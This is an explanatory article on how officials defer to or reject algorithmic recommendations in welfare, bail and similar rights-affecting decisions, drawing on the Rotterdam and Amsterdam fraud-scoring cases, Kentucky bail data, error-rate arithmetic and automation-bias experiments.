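# Human reliance on algorithmic recommendations in decisions that affect people's rights

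## How people work with decision-support systems, and what can go wrong

A decision-support system is software that gives a human decision-maker a score, ranking, summary or recommendation, while the human formally decides. Judges use such systems to set bail, welfare offices to pick claims to investigate, and child-protection hotlines to screen calls. Recruiters and border officials also use them. Many of these decisions are rights-affecting, meaning that they can limit or take away a person's liberty, income, family life, residence, work or equal treatment. Agencies usually defend the use of these systems by saying that an official makes the final decision, and laws often rely on that official to catch the software's errors. Researchers call this arrangement human oversight. Whether it works depends on what officials do with the advice, since they can accept bad advice or reject good advice.

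### One claimant's file

In 2021, Rotterdam investigated Pepita Ceelie, a chronically ill woman on welfare, for fraud after the city's risk-scoring algorithm selected her. The Pulitzer Center's *This Algorithm Could Ruin Your Life* (2023) describes her case. It is based on an investigation by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and WIRED magazine, which obtained the model, its training data and its user manuals from the city.

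Rotterdam's model used data the city already held. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Re-examining benefit recipients* entry lists two sources, the city's benefits administration and the system in which it records clients' progress in finding work. The model used 315 factors. Some were plain facts such as age, and others were a social worker's impressions, such as how outgoing the person was. The city had trained the model on 12,707 earlier investigations.

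Out of this came a score between 0 and 1. The journalists rebuilt the system and let Ceelie type in her own details. An imaginary average recipient started at 0.3483. Having no plan for finding work raised that to 0.4174, and twenty years in the same home brought it down to 0.3891. Her address outside central Rotterdam pushed it back above 0.4, and switching from male to female took it to 0.5123. After she had entered her adult son, who doesn't live with her, and her divorce, she ended at 0.643, which counted as high risk. (This number comes from the reconstruction. The score in the city's own file may have differed.)

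The city invited the people with the highest scores to an interview, unless it had investigated them recently. An official called an "income consultant" then took over. Investigators asked Ceelie to explain why her brother had sent her €150 for her sixtieth birthday. They took more than five months to close the case and found no wrongdoing.

Other files ended with a penalty. Oran, a pseudonym for another Rotterdam resident, got a letter in February 2018 telling him that he was under investigation. The city then decided to withhold €6,000 from his future benefits, over a loan from a relative plus fines. He cleared his name in June 2021, after two court appeals. The city had selected him as one of a group of single men, without using the algorithm. His case is therefore not an example of deference to a score, but it does show the harm that a decision at the end of this process could do.

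Rotterdam states in the public register that the model processed neither age nor health status, but the journalists list age among the factors and report that a history of depression helped raise Oran's score. The city rebuilt the model every year, so the two descriptions may concern different versions. Still, the journalists had the model itself, so their account deserves more weight on this point than a summary in the register.

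Rotterdam's defence was that a human consultant always made the decision about the benefit, which seems to be true. The consultant could clear Ceelie, and did. But the score had already determined who would be questioned, which is why Ceelie had to account for a birthday present.

### Predictions and recommendations

A prediction estimates what will happen or, in a fraud case, what an investigator would find. A recommendation is advice to the official about what to do in response. For example, Ceelie's score of 0.643 was a prediction, while "invite this woman for an interview" was a recommendation. Someone has to choose the threshold at which a prediction leads to a recommendation.

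Amsterdam's Smart Check, which the city piloted on new welfare applications in 2023, shows how a threshold turns predictions into recommendations. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the model computed a score from 15 features, and every application above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. Applicants scoring 0.55 and 0.57 had almost the same predicted risk, but only the second would be investigated. Lighthouse Reports' analysis of the pilot suggests that the city set the threshold too low and so flagged too many people. Moving the threshold would have changed many recommendations without changing any predictions.

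Where should the line go? McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, use a standard rule from decision theory. Take a bail judge. Let *c*₁ be the cost of jailing a defendant who would have caused no trouble, and *c*₂ the cost of releasing one who commits a crime or fails to appear. A judge who wants to keep the expected cost down should release whenever the probability of a bad outcome is no higher than

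*p*\* = *c*₁ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂)

If wrongly releasing a defendant is as bad as wrongly detaining one, the threshold for detention is a predicted risk of 50%. If a wrong release is three times as bad, the threshold drops to 25%, and a defendant with a predicted risk of 40% is detained instead of released, although his risk is the same. A recommendation therefore depends on a judgement about how much weight to give harm to different people, and an official who reads it as a technical finding adopts that judgement without noticing.

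There is some evidence from Kentucky that officials respond to the recommendation itself. The state's courts have used algorithmic risk assessments since 1976. In June 2011 the state passed a law that recommended release without money bail for defendants in the low and moderate risk bands and made no recommendation for the high band. McKay's *Who decides?* (2025) describes how the economist Alex Albright used this change to compare defendants on either side of the cut-off between the moderate band, which ended at a score of 13, and the high band, which began at 14. After the law, judges released defendants just below the cut-off without money bail more often, but did not change how they treated those just above it. McKay puts the increase at 50%, while the abstract of Albright's paper, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, gives 30–40% for marginal cases.

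Albright interprets the recommendation as protecting judges from some of the blame for a release that went wrong, since the legislature would now share it. McLaughlin and Spiess include the same idea in their model as an extra personal penalty for mistakes that an official makes against the advice. They add that a high score can act as an implicit recommendation even without a written one. An agency that shows its staff only a score may therefore still influence their decisions.

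### Too much deference, too little, and the uneven kind

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice while neglecting information that contradicts it. Psychologists first studied it among pilots, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points to evidence of it in newer AI-assisted work such as medical diagnosis. It produces two sorts of error:

- A **commission error** is acting on wrong automated advice. A caseworker stops a benefit because the system has matched the claimant to somebody else's bank account, although the right statements are in the file.
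- An **omission error** is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. A caseworker passes a forged payslip because the application arrived without a warning.

Complacency is closely related to automation bias, and *Computer Says No* (2021), a paper on decision support in public organisations, treats the two as similar. Complacency concerns attention, whereas automation bias concerns the decision. For example, a complacent official who has seen two hundred sound recommendations in a row stops opening the attachments. The official can go on like this for months without making a mistake, as long as the tool happens to be right.

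Nor does every wrong acceptance come from automation bias. If nothing in the file contradicts the advice, a conscientious official will follow it too.

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject advice from an algorithm that one would accept from a person. For example, a recruiter might ignore an algorithm's high ranking of a candidate whom she would have interviewed on a colleague's recommendation. Researchers often use a looser definition. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared members of the American public with cadets at the West Point military academy, counted any failure to follow correct algorithmic advice as aversion. By this measure, aversion was more common in both groups than automation bias, or following wrong advice, which occurred in 9.0% of trials for the public and 3.9% for the cadets. But people can also reject correct advice for a sensible reason that happens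 not to apply, and counting rejections doesn't distinguish those cases from dislike of computers.

Selective adherence means following advice more often when it fits one's own beliefs or stereotypes. For example, a caseworker might accept a fraud warning about a migrant family at once but double-check the same warning about a family like his own. The Intercept (2020) reported a possible example from Kentucky, where a 2019 study found that judges were more likely to override a moderate risk score (that is, depart from the system's recommendation) and set cash bail when the defendant was Black. The judges may have known things about these defendants that the score left out, so the pattern alone doesn't establish their motive. Averages can also hide selective adherence, because an office can follow 90% of recommendations overall and still give one group's cases far less scrutiny.

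### What an agreement rate hides

Agencies can easily count how often their officials agree with the software, but that number is close to useless for judging the officials, as an invented example shows.

A tool handles 1,000 cases and gets 50 of them wrong. A reviewer goes through all of them.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation correct | 912 | 38 | 950 |
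| Recommendation wrong | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 932 | 68 | 1,000 |

The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong recommendations that a person accepts, here 20 of 50, or 40%. The under-reliance rate is the share of correct recommendations that a person rejects, here 38 of 950, or 4%. The agreement rate is 93.2%.

Two other reviewers have the same agreement rate. One never reads the files and rejects 68 of them at random, so only about 3 of her rejections are of wrong recommendations. The other rejects every wrong recommendation, along with some correct ones. Each case in this example has only two possible outcomes, so rejecting a wrong recommendation corrects the error.

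| Reviewer | Agreement | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Wrong decisions at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 93.2% | 40% | 4% | 58 |
| Rejects 68 at random | 93.2% | 94% | 6.8% | 112 |
| Catches every error | 93.2% | 0% | 1.9% | 18 |

How often reviewers agree with a tool depends mostly on the tool's accuracy. When 95% of its recommendations are right, a perfect reviewer will agree with 95% of them, and a reviewer who simply accepts most recommendations will have a similar agreement rate.

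The first reviewer also ends up with 58 wrong decisions, while the tool alone would have made 50. She corrected 30 errors and added 38. Her under-reliance rate is low, but it applies to the cases the tool got right, and there are nineteen times as many of those as cases it got wrong. This outcome is plausible, since *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) cites several experiments in which people were typically wrong about when to depart from algorithmic advice.

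*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews experiments on "appropriate reliance", a person's ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. The review kept 22 studies from 729 search results, and 20 of the 22 used novices. It excluded, among others, studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching. Questionnaires about trust are also not enough to measure appropriate reliance, because a person can distrust a system and still have to use it.

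Even good studies measure reliance differently. Many ask participants for a first answer, show them the advice, then ask again. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two common measures. The "switch fraction" is how often people change their answer to match the advice, and the "weight of advice" is how far they move towards it on a scale. Both can be calculated without knowing whether the advice was correct. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts over-reliance only when someone starts with the right answer, sees wrong advice and changes to the wrong answer. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) also looks only at cases where the person's first answer differed from the advice.

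The choice of which cases to count can greatly change the measured rate of over-reliance. In the earlier example of 50 wrong recommendations, suppose the reviewer had made the same mistake on her own in 10 cases before seeing the advice. In the other 40, she disagreed at first but gave way 10 times. She accepts 20 of the 50 wrong recommendations, or 40%, but her over-reliance is 10 of 40, or 25%, counting only the cases where she first disagreed. Readers who compare percentages across experiments need to check which cases were counted. In an office, there is often no first answer to compare. In Amsterdam's pilot, for example, officials received applications that were already labelled.

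Outside the laboratory, often nobody knows which recommendations were wrong. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs a model that flags risky requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. In the fairness assessment in the DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a flag counts as "correct" if an official then refuses the payment. So if the model wrongly flags a request and the official wrongly refuses it, the flag still counts as correct.

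The department's officials see no risk rating and don't know that the model sent them the case. They also receive a random sample of requests that the model rated low-risk. Because they can't defer to a score they don't see, their refusals are much better evidence than refusals by staff who see a risk flag. This safeguard doesn't help when misleading documents lead to the same error in both the model's rating and the official's decision.

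### Who bears the mistake

The most serious risk is the loss of liberty. In August 2018 a judge in Fayette County, Kentucky, set bail of $7,500 for Keith White, who faced drug and gun charges. He couldn't pay and spent 83 days in jail before his trial. McKay notes that people in jail are more likely to plead guilty, so a bail decision can affect whether a defendant is convicted.

In Rotterdam, the right at stake is social security. A mother of three, whom the Pulitzer Center account calls Imane, lost her benefits for a month in 2019 and could pay only her rent. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examines child-welfare hotlines, where the right to family life is at stake because a call screener's decision can lead to an investigation of a family. All of these cases also involve the right to equal treatment. Lighthouse Reports found that Amsterdam's first model was almost twice as likely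 to wrongly select applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one.

Algorithmic recommendations can also affect the rights a person needs to contest a decision: a fair hearing, reasons for it, and a remedy. Auditors found that people in Rotterdam could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them, and it is hard to contest a suspicion without knowing its source. Oran waited five months for the risk scores he had requested and more than three years to get a remedy.

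The British safeguard of hiding the model's score from officials protects their judgement but somewhat weakens the claimant's right to reasons. An official who doesn't know that the model picked a case can't tell the claimant that it did. According to the December 2025 record of the DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, claimants can appeal a refusal in the ordinary way, and no separate process exists for the model.

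A wrong denial harms the claimant or defendant, usually at once, while a wrong grant mostly harms other people, such as taxpayers, the victim of a crime that a released defendant commits, or a child whom a screener left in danger. Sometimes a wrong grant also harms the recipient. In the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry for Smart Check, Amsterdam gives the debts that build up when people receive benefits unlawfully as one of its reasons for checking applications.

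The two mistakes also differ in how easy they are to discover. A judge may learn from the newspaper that they released the wrong person, but will never learn that they jailed the wrong person, because a defendant in a cell has no chance to turn up for trial voluntarily. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Outcomes are visible only for some people, such as released defendants, so nobody can observe the errors about the rest. McKay points out that this may push decision-makers towards harshness. The pattern is partly reversed in welfare, where claimants can appeal a wrong refusal but hardly anyone appeals against money they should not have received.

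An over-reliance rate of 40% doesn't show whether the errors were wrongful denials or wrongful payments. The 20 wrong recommendations that the reviewer accepted could have left 20 households without an income or paid 20 fraudulent claims in full, and the rate would be the same. Measuring how a reviewer's deference affects people requires counting the two kinds of error separately.

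## Theories of why reviewers defer, and when their review helps

The reviewer in the invented example accepted 20 of the 50 wrong recommendations she saw. Perhaps she was busy with something else, or checking took too much effort. She may have lost the skill to recognise the errors, or feared blame for disagreeing with the software. She may also have done nothing wrong, because following a tool that is usually right can be her best policy. An agency needs to know which explanation is true because more training, for example, won't help an official who notices the error and keeps quiet about it.

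### Limited attention

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed studies of complacency and automation bias and explained both with one model based on attention. Researchers had usually treated the two as separate problems. The review found that complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. A caseworker who approves recommendations between phone calls is in that position.

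Reviewers are more likely to defer to a reliable tool. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) notes that people can sensibly turn to other work when a system is reliable. If nothing bad happens for a while, they may develop what Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness".

Advice can also affect what a reviewer notices within a single file. A judge who sees a high risk score first tends to notice the facts that fit it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. The judge may read every page and still agree with the score, so time spent on a file is weak evidence of independent review.

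If officials defer because of inattention, they should catch more errors when the agency removes competing work, and fewer after a long run of sound advice. Anchoring should weaken if they form a view of the case before they see the score.

### The effort of checking

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) treats deference as a choice rather than the inevitable result of mental laziness. People can do the task themselves, verify the advice, or accept it, and they weigh the effort each option takes against its benefit. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) explains that, as a result, a rational user won't verify the advice if the effort of checking outweighs the risk of accepting a wrong answer.

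Suppose a tool is wrong in 5% of cases, and a careful check takes 12 minutes and finds 60% of the errors. An official would have to check about 33 files to find one error, which takes nearly seven hours. She does the work, but most of the benefit goes to a claimant she may never meet. It can therefore be rational for her to skip the check even when that is bad for claimants.

On this account, over-reliance should fall when checking takes less effort or when people are rewarded more for accuracy. An explanation that takes as long to work through as the file shouldn't help. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style* reports some support from earlier experiments, in which people engaged more with explanations when good performance earned a larger reward. An office that judges its staff by the number of cases they close rewards them for checking less.

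The attention and effort accounts are hard to tell apart in a busy office, since both imply less checking under a heavy workload. But a bonus for accuracy should make a large difference if people are choosing not to check, and a smaller one if they can't keep their attention on the task.

### Loss of skill when errors are rare

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses people who run industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the system and take over when it fails. But people keep a skill only by using it. An expert who has only watched for a long time may perform like a beginner, repeatedly overshooting the target when changing a setting instead of reaching it with a few smooth actions. Taking over also requires more skill than usual, because something has already gone wrong.

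Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Requiring officials to tick a box confirming that they have reviewed a file may have the same weakness.

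The half-hour limit probably doesn't apply in a welfare office, where a caseworker gets a new file every few minutes instead of staring at a dial. The argument about skill carries over better. Bainbridge reported a concern that the first people to monitor automated plants were former manual operators, whose skills later generations would lack. An office that introduces a tool today has staff who have assessed claims without it for years. Their success at catching errors in the first year is little evidence of how well recruits will do ten years later. If skill loss causes deference, deference should grow over years, too slowly for an hour-long experiment to detect.

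Bainbridge suggested giving operators a short period of manual control in each shift, or practice on a simulator. Pilots are now similarly encouraged to fly by hand from time to time, according to The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI*. A benefits office could do the same by having staff decide some files without the algorithm's advice.

But skilled people don't always defer. Bainbridge knew of one plant where operators switched the process to manual at night when no managers were present. Staff who take pride in their judgement may reject good advice, so maintaining their skills could reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance.

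### Fear of blame

In all the explanations so far, the official doesn't notice the error, but an official may also notice it and follow the advice anyway. Sterz and colleagues suggest that this can happen when staff must file a report after each override. An official who doubts she could justify an override in writing may let the advice stand.

The threshold rule for bail decisions can be adapted to describe her choice. Let *B*ₒ be the blame she expects for a wrong override and *B*ₐ the blame for accepting wrong advice. To keep her expected blame down, she should override only when the probability that the advice is wrong exceeds

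*B*ₒ / (*B*ₒ + *B*ₐ)

If wrongly following advice and wrongly overriding it bring equal blame, a reviewer who wants to minimize blame overrides whenever the advice is more likely wrong than right. If a wrong override brings three times as much blame, she overrides only when she is more than 75% sure the advice is wrong, so she sometimes follows advice she thinks is probably wrong. This account fits Albright's interpretation of the Kentucky bail data, that a recommendation shields judges from some of the blame.

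Researchers could test for fear of blame by asking officials in confidence, before they decide, whether they agree with the advice. When the advice is wrong, an official who missed the error will say yes, while one who fears blame will say no and then follow it. Counting overrides before and after an agency starts requiring a report for each one is a weaker test, because writing a report also takes effort. Requiring the same report for acceptances would make the effort equal, so any remaining reluctance to override would be easier to attribute to fear of blame.

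Accountability can also improve review. Sterz and colleagues expect that officials who must explain themselves may prepare more carefully. The effect probably depends on whether they must explain every decision or only their disagreements with the software.

### When deference is correct

Suppose a tool errs in 5% of cases and an official working alone errs in 20%. If each case has two possible outcomes and the tool's mistakes are unrelated to the official's, the two will disagree in 230 of 1,000 cases. The tool will be right in 190 of those and the official in 40. If she cannot tell which cases are which, she should follow the tool every time, which produces 50 errors instead of the 200 she would make alone.

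A reviewer could have an over-reliance rate of 100% and still be doing as well as she can with what she knows, so a high rate alone doesn't prove bias.

Bainbridge saw the same difficulty in the control room. She argued that if a company installs a computer because human judgement isn't good enough, a human has "an impossible task" in reviewing it, with no basis for deciding which of the computer's decisions to accept.

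An official's review can help even if she is less accurate than the tool on average, because she may know more about a particular case. For example, the file may contain a letter explaining a bank transfer, and the tool may be unable to read letters. An official who ignores that letter shows automation bias, but if finding it would take a week, deferring to the tool may be reasonable.

### When review reduces errors

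Whether review helps overall depends on how many errors the reviewer removes and how many she adds. Let *e* be the share of the tool's recommendations that are wrong, *h* the share of those errors that the reviewer catches and puts right, and *f* the share of correct recommendations that she wrongly rejects. In *N* cases the tool alone makes *eN* errors. The reviewer removes *ehN* of them and adds (1 − *e*)*fN* new ones. Total errors fall only if

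*e*·*h* > (1 − *e*)·*f*

In the 1,000-case example, *e* is 5%, *h* is 60% (30 of 50) and *f* is 4% (38 of 950). The left side is 0.030 and the right side is 0.038, so the condition fails, and her review raises the total from 50 errors to 58. At the same *f*, she would have to catch more than 76% of the tool's errors to reduce the total.

The same reviewer would be useful with a worse tool:

| Tool's error rate | Errors by the tool alone | Corrected | Added | Errors after review |
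|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 120 | 32 | 112 |
| 10% | 100 | 60 | 36 | 76 |
| 5% | 50 | 30 | 38 | 58 |
| 1% | 10 | 6 | 40 | 44 |

Her review does as much good as harm when the tool is wrong in 6.25% of cases. Below that error rate, each improvement in the tool makes her review more harmful if *h* and *f* stay the same, but both may change. With a very good tool, an attentive official might learn to reject less, which lowers *f*. But if Bainbridge is right, she also gets less practice and catches fewer errors, which lowers *h*. If she stops rejecting recommendations altogether, *h* and *f* are both zero and her review has no effect.

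The condition is simpler to apply when each case has two possible outcomes, because review then reduces errors if more than half of the overrides are right. In the example, 30 of 68 were right, or 44%. An agency could therefore estimate whether review reduces errors by re-examining a sample of overrides rather than every file. This works better for benefit claims, where investigators can find further documents, than for bail, where the selective labels problem makes it hard to tell which overrides were right.

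The condition also treats all errors as equally bad. Suppose the 30 corrected errors were all wrongful refusals of a benefit and the 38 new ones were all wrongful payments. The reviewer would increase total errors, but would still be worth keeping for anyone who thinks a wrongful refusal is at least 1.3 times as bad as a wrongful payment.

### What a person may be owed besides accuracy

If the agency removes the reviewer because she adds eight errors per thousand cases, a claimant whose benefit the tool then stops has nobody to tell that the suspicious €150 was a birthday present. Even if the tool's decisions about people like her are more accurate than any official's would be, she can still object that the agency took away her income without considering her explanation, and a lower error rate doesn't answer that objection.

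The case for individual consideration is partly practical. A score compares a person with others who have similar records, and the tool may have no field for what sets her apart. Sterz and colleagues list better judgement of unusual cases among the hopes people have for human oversight. Individual consideration is also a matter of respect, because someone who is about to lose her home or her liberty has a claim to be heard and to get reasons that address her own situation, even if the hearing does not change the result.

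However, the eight additional errors also affect real people. A hearing can also bring in the reviewer's prejudices, and it does little good if the person conducting it has no power to change the decision. These objections are serious, but an agency can limit the harm by reviewing only recommendations that go against someone. The errors that such a review adds will be undeserved payments or releases, so no other claimant will lose benefits because of it. Such errors are often acceptable in welfare but harder to defend in bail, where a wrong release can lead to violence.

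An overseer's needs may therefore depend on the purpose of the oversight. According to *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment in which participants oversaw a drone, designers should give overseers understanding and a real choice if the main aim is to prevent ethically undesirable outcomes. Both may matter less if the only aim is better performance.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues start from the idea that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk. They argue that a reviewer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions.

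| Condition | What the reviewer needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | An action that really changes the outcome | The organisation ignores her overrides by default |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the case, the tool and the effects of stepping in | She sees a score but not the documents behind it |
| Self-control | The ability to choose an action and carry it out, which includes staying attentive | The work is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders |
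| Fitting intentions | The wish to reduce risk while giving other interests their due | A racist reviewer overrides high rankings of applicants of colour |

Under the definition Sterz and colleagues use, someone with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome. They therefore summarize effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough in a given setting.

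The explanations of deference fit this scheme fairly well. Distraction weakens self-control, lost skill weakens epistemic access, and fear of blame distorts intentions. Time pressure can undermine several conditions at once. Sterz and colleagues also warn that an official's duties may conflict, for example when a personnel manager must both invite the best candidates and correct the tool's unfairness.

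An agency has to check the conditions separately for each kind of harm. Rotterdam's income consultants, for example, had causal power over the final decision on a benefit but none over who was selected for investigation.

The conditions are less useful as a checklist. The reviewer in the 1,000-case example makes the results worse even if she has full authority, plenty of time and good intentions. Sterz and colleagues could fairly reply that she lacks sufficient epistemic access, since she can't tell good advice from bad. But an agency couldn't learn that from her job description; it would have to count her corrections and her mistakes.

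Employers can't order someone to have fitting intentions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which applies the four conditions to the design of oversight jobs, suggests that work people find motivating makes fitting intentions more likely. It also recommends stimulating tasks and real autonomy, which a queue of near-identical approvals doesn't offer.

### The moral crumple zone

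*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a human operator who has responsibility without much control can take the blame for an accident, which protects the reputation of the technology. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made it worse by shutting off pumps that the safety system had started. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and the operators relied on a misleading reading. Managers had also ignored filters that kept clogging. Early news coverage still focused on human error.

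Elish expects crumple zones mainly in the immediate aftermath of a highly publicised accident. One exception was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer. The accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault. Elish's article concerns public perceptions of blame, particularly in the United States, and doesn't cover legal liability.

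On that basis, the idea fits many rights-affecting decisions poorly. Wrongful benefit decisions usually come to light slowly, which gives an inquiry time to examine the agency and its software. A judge will face immediate publicity if a released defendant kills someone, and blaming the judge may be unfair. But the judge had the file, a hearing and the legal authority to ignore the score, which is far more control than the operators at Three Mile Island had. The idea fits best when a junior official has a few minutes per case and cannot see the tool's inputs, such as a hotline screener who follows a low risk score for a child who later dies.

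Officials may follow algorithmic advice to avoid blame, even if doing so might not protect them after a scandal. Most of the wrong recommendations they accept are never noticed, so following the advice is usually the safe choice.

Officials who are exposed to blame may still not feel responsible. In *Don't blame me*, participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who did, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash. The experiment measured how overseers saw themselves, and doesn't show whom the public would blame. An official who feels she has no control over the outcome has less reason to look for errors.

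An agency can also protect its software from scrutiny without blaming anyone in particular. Rotterdam's defence was that a consultant always made the decision, which could draw attention away from the model. Green similarly criticises oversight policies because they can lend legitimacy to flawed tools.

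## Experiments on whether people follow wrong advice

In laboratory experiments, researchers plant wrong recommendations and count how many people accept them. This is harder to measure in an office, where nobody may ever learn which recommendations were wrong. Researchers can also randomly assign people to work with or without the tool, which shows whether the tool caused the mistakes.

### The flight simulator

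Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the classic experiment in 1999. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) summarised it for pilots. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, gives a longer account with matching figures.

Eighty students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred in a basic flight simulator while watching gauges and a map. Whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker on the map, they had to press the correct button. This happened 100 times over about an hour. Half the students also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told them that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

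Students who had the aid missed 41% of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3%. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed 65% of them. Nearly a quarter of the students followed all six, although they could have caught each mistake by glancing at a gauge they knew to be accurate.

The evidence on omission errors is stronger because it includes a control group that worked without the aid. Commission errors can't be compared this way, because they consist of following the aid's wrong advice.

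Yet the aid improved accuracy overall. Students with the aid responded correctly to 88.7% of the 100 events, compared with 83.7% for students without it. On the 88 events the aid handled correctly, the figures were 94% and 82%. An agency that looked only at total accuracy could reasonably call such a tool a success, but it would not notice that its staff had become much worse at the cases the tool got wrong.

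On average, the students guessed that the aid announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. They relied on it too much even though they underrated it, which is another reason to doubt questionnaires about trust. Students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

Skitka then tested whether a second person would help. In an experiment with 144 students, some worked alone and others worked in pairs, with both members responsible for monitoring. Participants followed 54% of the wrong instructions on average, and pairs did no better than individuals. Requiring a second signature on an agency's decisions may therefore not catch more wrong recommendations.

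Professional pilots made similar mistakes. During a simulated flight, the cockpit display showed a false engine-fire message. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators of fire were available. According to Aviation Today, nearly all the pilots shut down the engine, then said in a questionnaire that the message alone wasn't enough to diagnose a fire.

In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues report that pilots tended to "remember" confirming signs that had never appeared. If caseworkers do the same, their explanations for agreeing with a recommendation are poor evidence that they checked it.

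The same experiment made some pilots formally accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who felt accountable anyway double-checked more and made fewer errors. However, the researchers found this only afterwards, and careful people may be more likely to feel accountable.

### Bail predictions

In *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019) found much less deference. They recruited 103 people in the United States, most of whom had served on a jury. Each participant read 50 short descriptions of real defendants from Broward County, Florida, and predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. Participants then saw a computer program's prediction, were told that the program was right for 68% of defendants, and could change their answer.

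Participants changed their answers after seeing the program's prediction in 390 of 5,150 cases, or 7.6%. This figure isn't comparable to the 65% in the flight simulator because it covers both right and wrong advice, so it isn't an over-reliance rate. Participants also agreed with the program 71.7% of the time before they saw its prediction, and in those cases they had no reason to change their answers. They initially disagreed with it in 1,458 cases, and that number fell by 290, or 20%, after they saw the prediction.

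Participants still deferred less than those in the simulator, probably for several reasons. The program was wrong about a third of defendants, so it deserved less deference. Participants had also committed to an answer before they saw the advice, and they didn't have to operate a joystick at the same time.

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues conclude that people follow lenient advice more readily, because 260 of the 390 changes were towards predicting no new crime. Their own counts also support a different reading. Participants started out harsher than the program, so they had far more occasions to move in the lenient direction:

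| Program's prediction | Initial disagreements | Net number resolved | Share resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new crime | 1,149 | 210 | 18% |
| New crime | 309 | 80 | 26% |

When participants disagreed with the program, harsh advice was more persuasive than lenient advice. The program made the group's predictions more lenient overall, but participants were more likely to change their minds about defendants they had judged safe.

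Two follow-up experiments tried to make people use the advice more. Telling participants after each case what the defendant had actually done had no detectable effect, and neither did paying them for correct predictions. Paying them to agree with the program raised the share of changed answers from about 8% to between 14% and 16%. Each version had only 20 participants, so it could have missed modest effects. Offices that count overrides against their staff also reward agreement, so they may have a similar effect.

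People may still skip checks because checking is work, even though the accuracy bonus failed. Participants in that experiment had only a short description, with no file behind it, so a bonus could not have led them to check more carefully. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes more direct evidence from a randomised trial of AI-assisted annotation, or data labelling, with 2,784 people. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, or when they already had a favourable view of AI. The second finding is only a correlation, because nobody can assign attitudes at random.

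### Aircraft and faces

*What is Human in Judgment?*, which compared West Point cadets with the public, used a task in which participants could check the advice by eye. They had up to ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The 236 cadets took part in 2025. The comparison group was 702 people from nine countries, aged 25 or under, who had attended university and done the same task in 2022.

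*What is Human in Judgment?* reports automation bias rates of 9.0% for the public and 3.9% for the cadets, as shares of all the trials analysed, including those with correct advice. The paper also uses a statistical model to estimate the share of each group that switched to the wrong answer when the algorithm was wrong, which is closer to an over-reliance rate. These estimates are 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets.

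Military training may explain the cadets' advantage, as the paper suggests, but the cadets were also much better at the task. In practice rounds without time pressure, they identified 77% of aircraft correctly, compared with 52% for the public. The public's score was hardly better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The cadets' advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but the samples also differed in nationality and year of testing, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of training.

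The experiment is decent evidence that people follow wrong advice, but poor evidence that they reject correct advice even more often, which both groups reportedly did in about 45% of trials. According to the paper, the analysis covered only cases where the algorithm contradicted the participant's first answer. But 702 people each doing five easier rounds, with an algorithm advising in four-ninths of them, would produce about 1,560 trials with advice in total. The paper analyses 1,592, so it seems to have included trials where the participant and the algorithm already agreed. If so, a participant who was right from the start, received matching advice and changed nothing would count as averse to algorithms.

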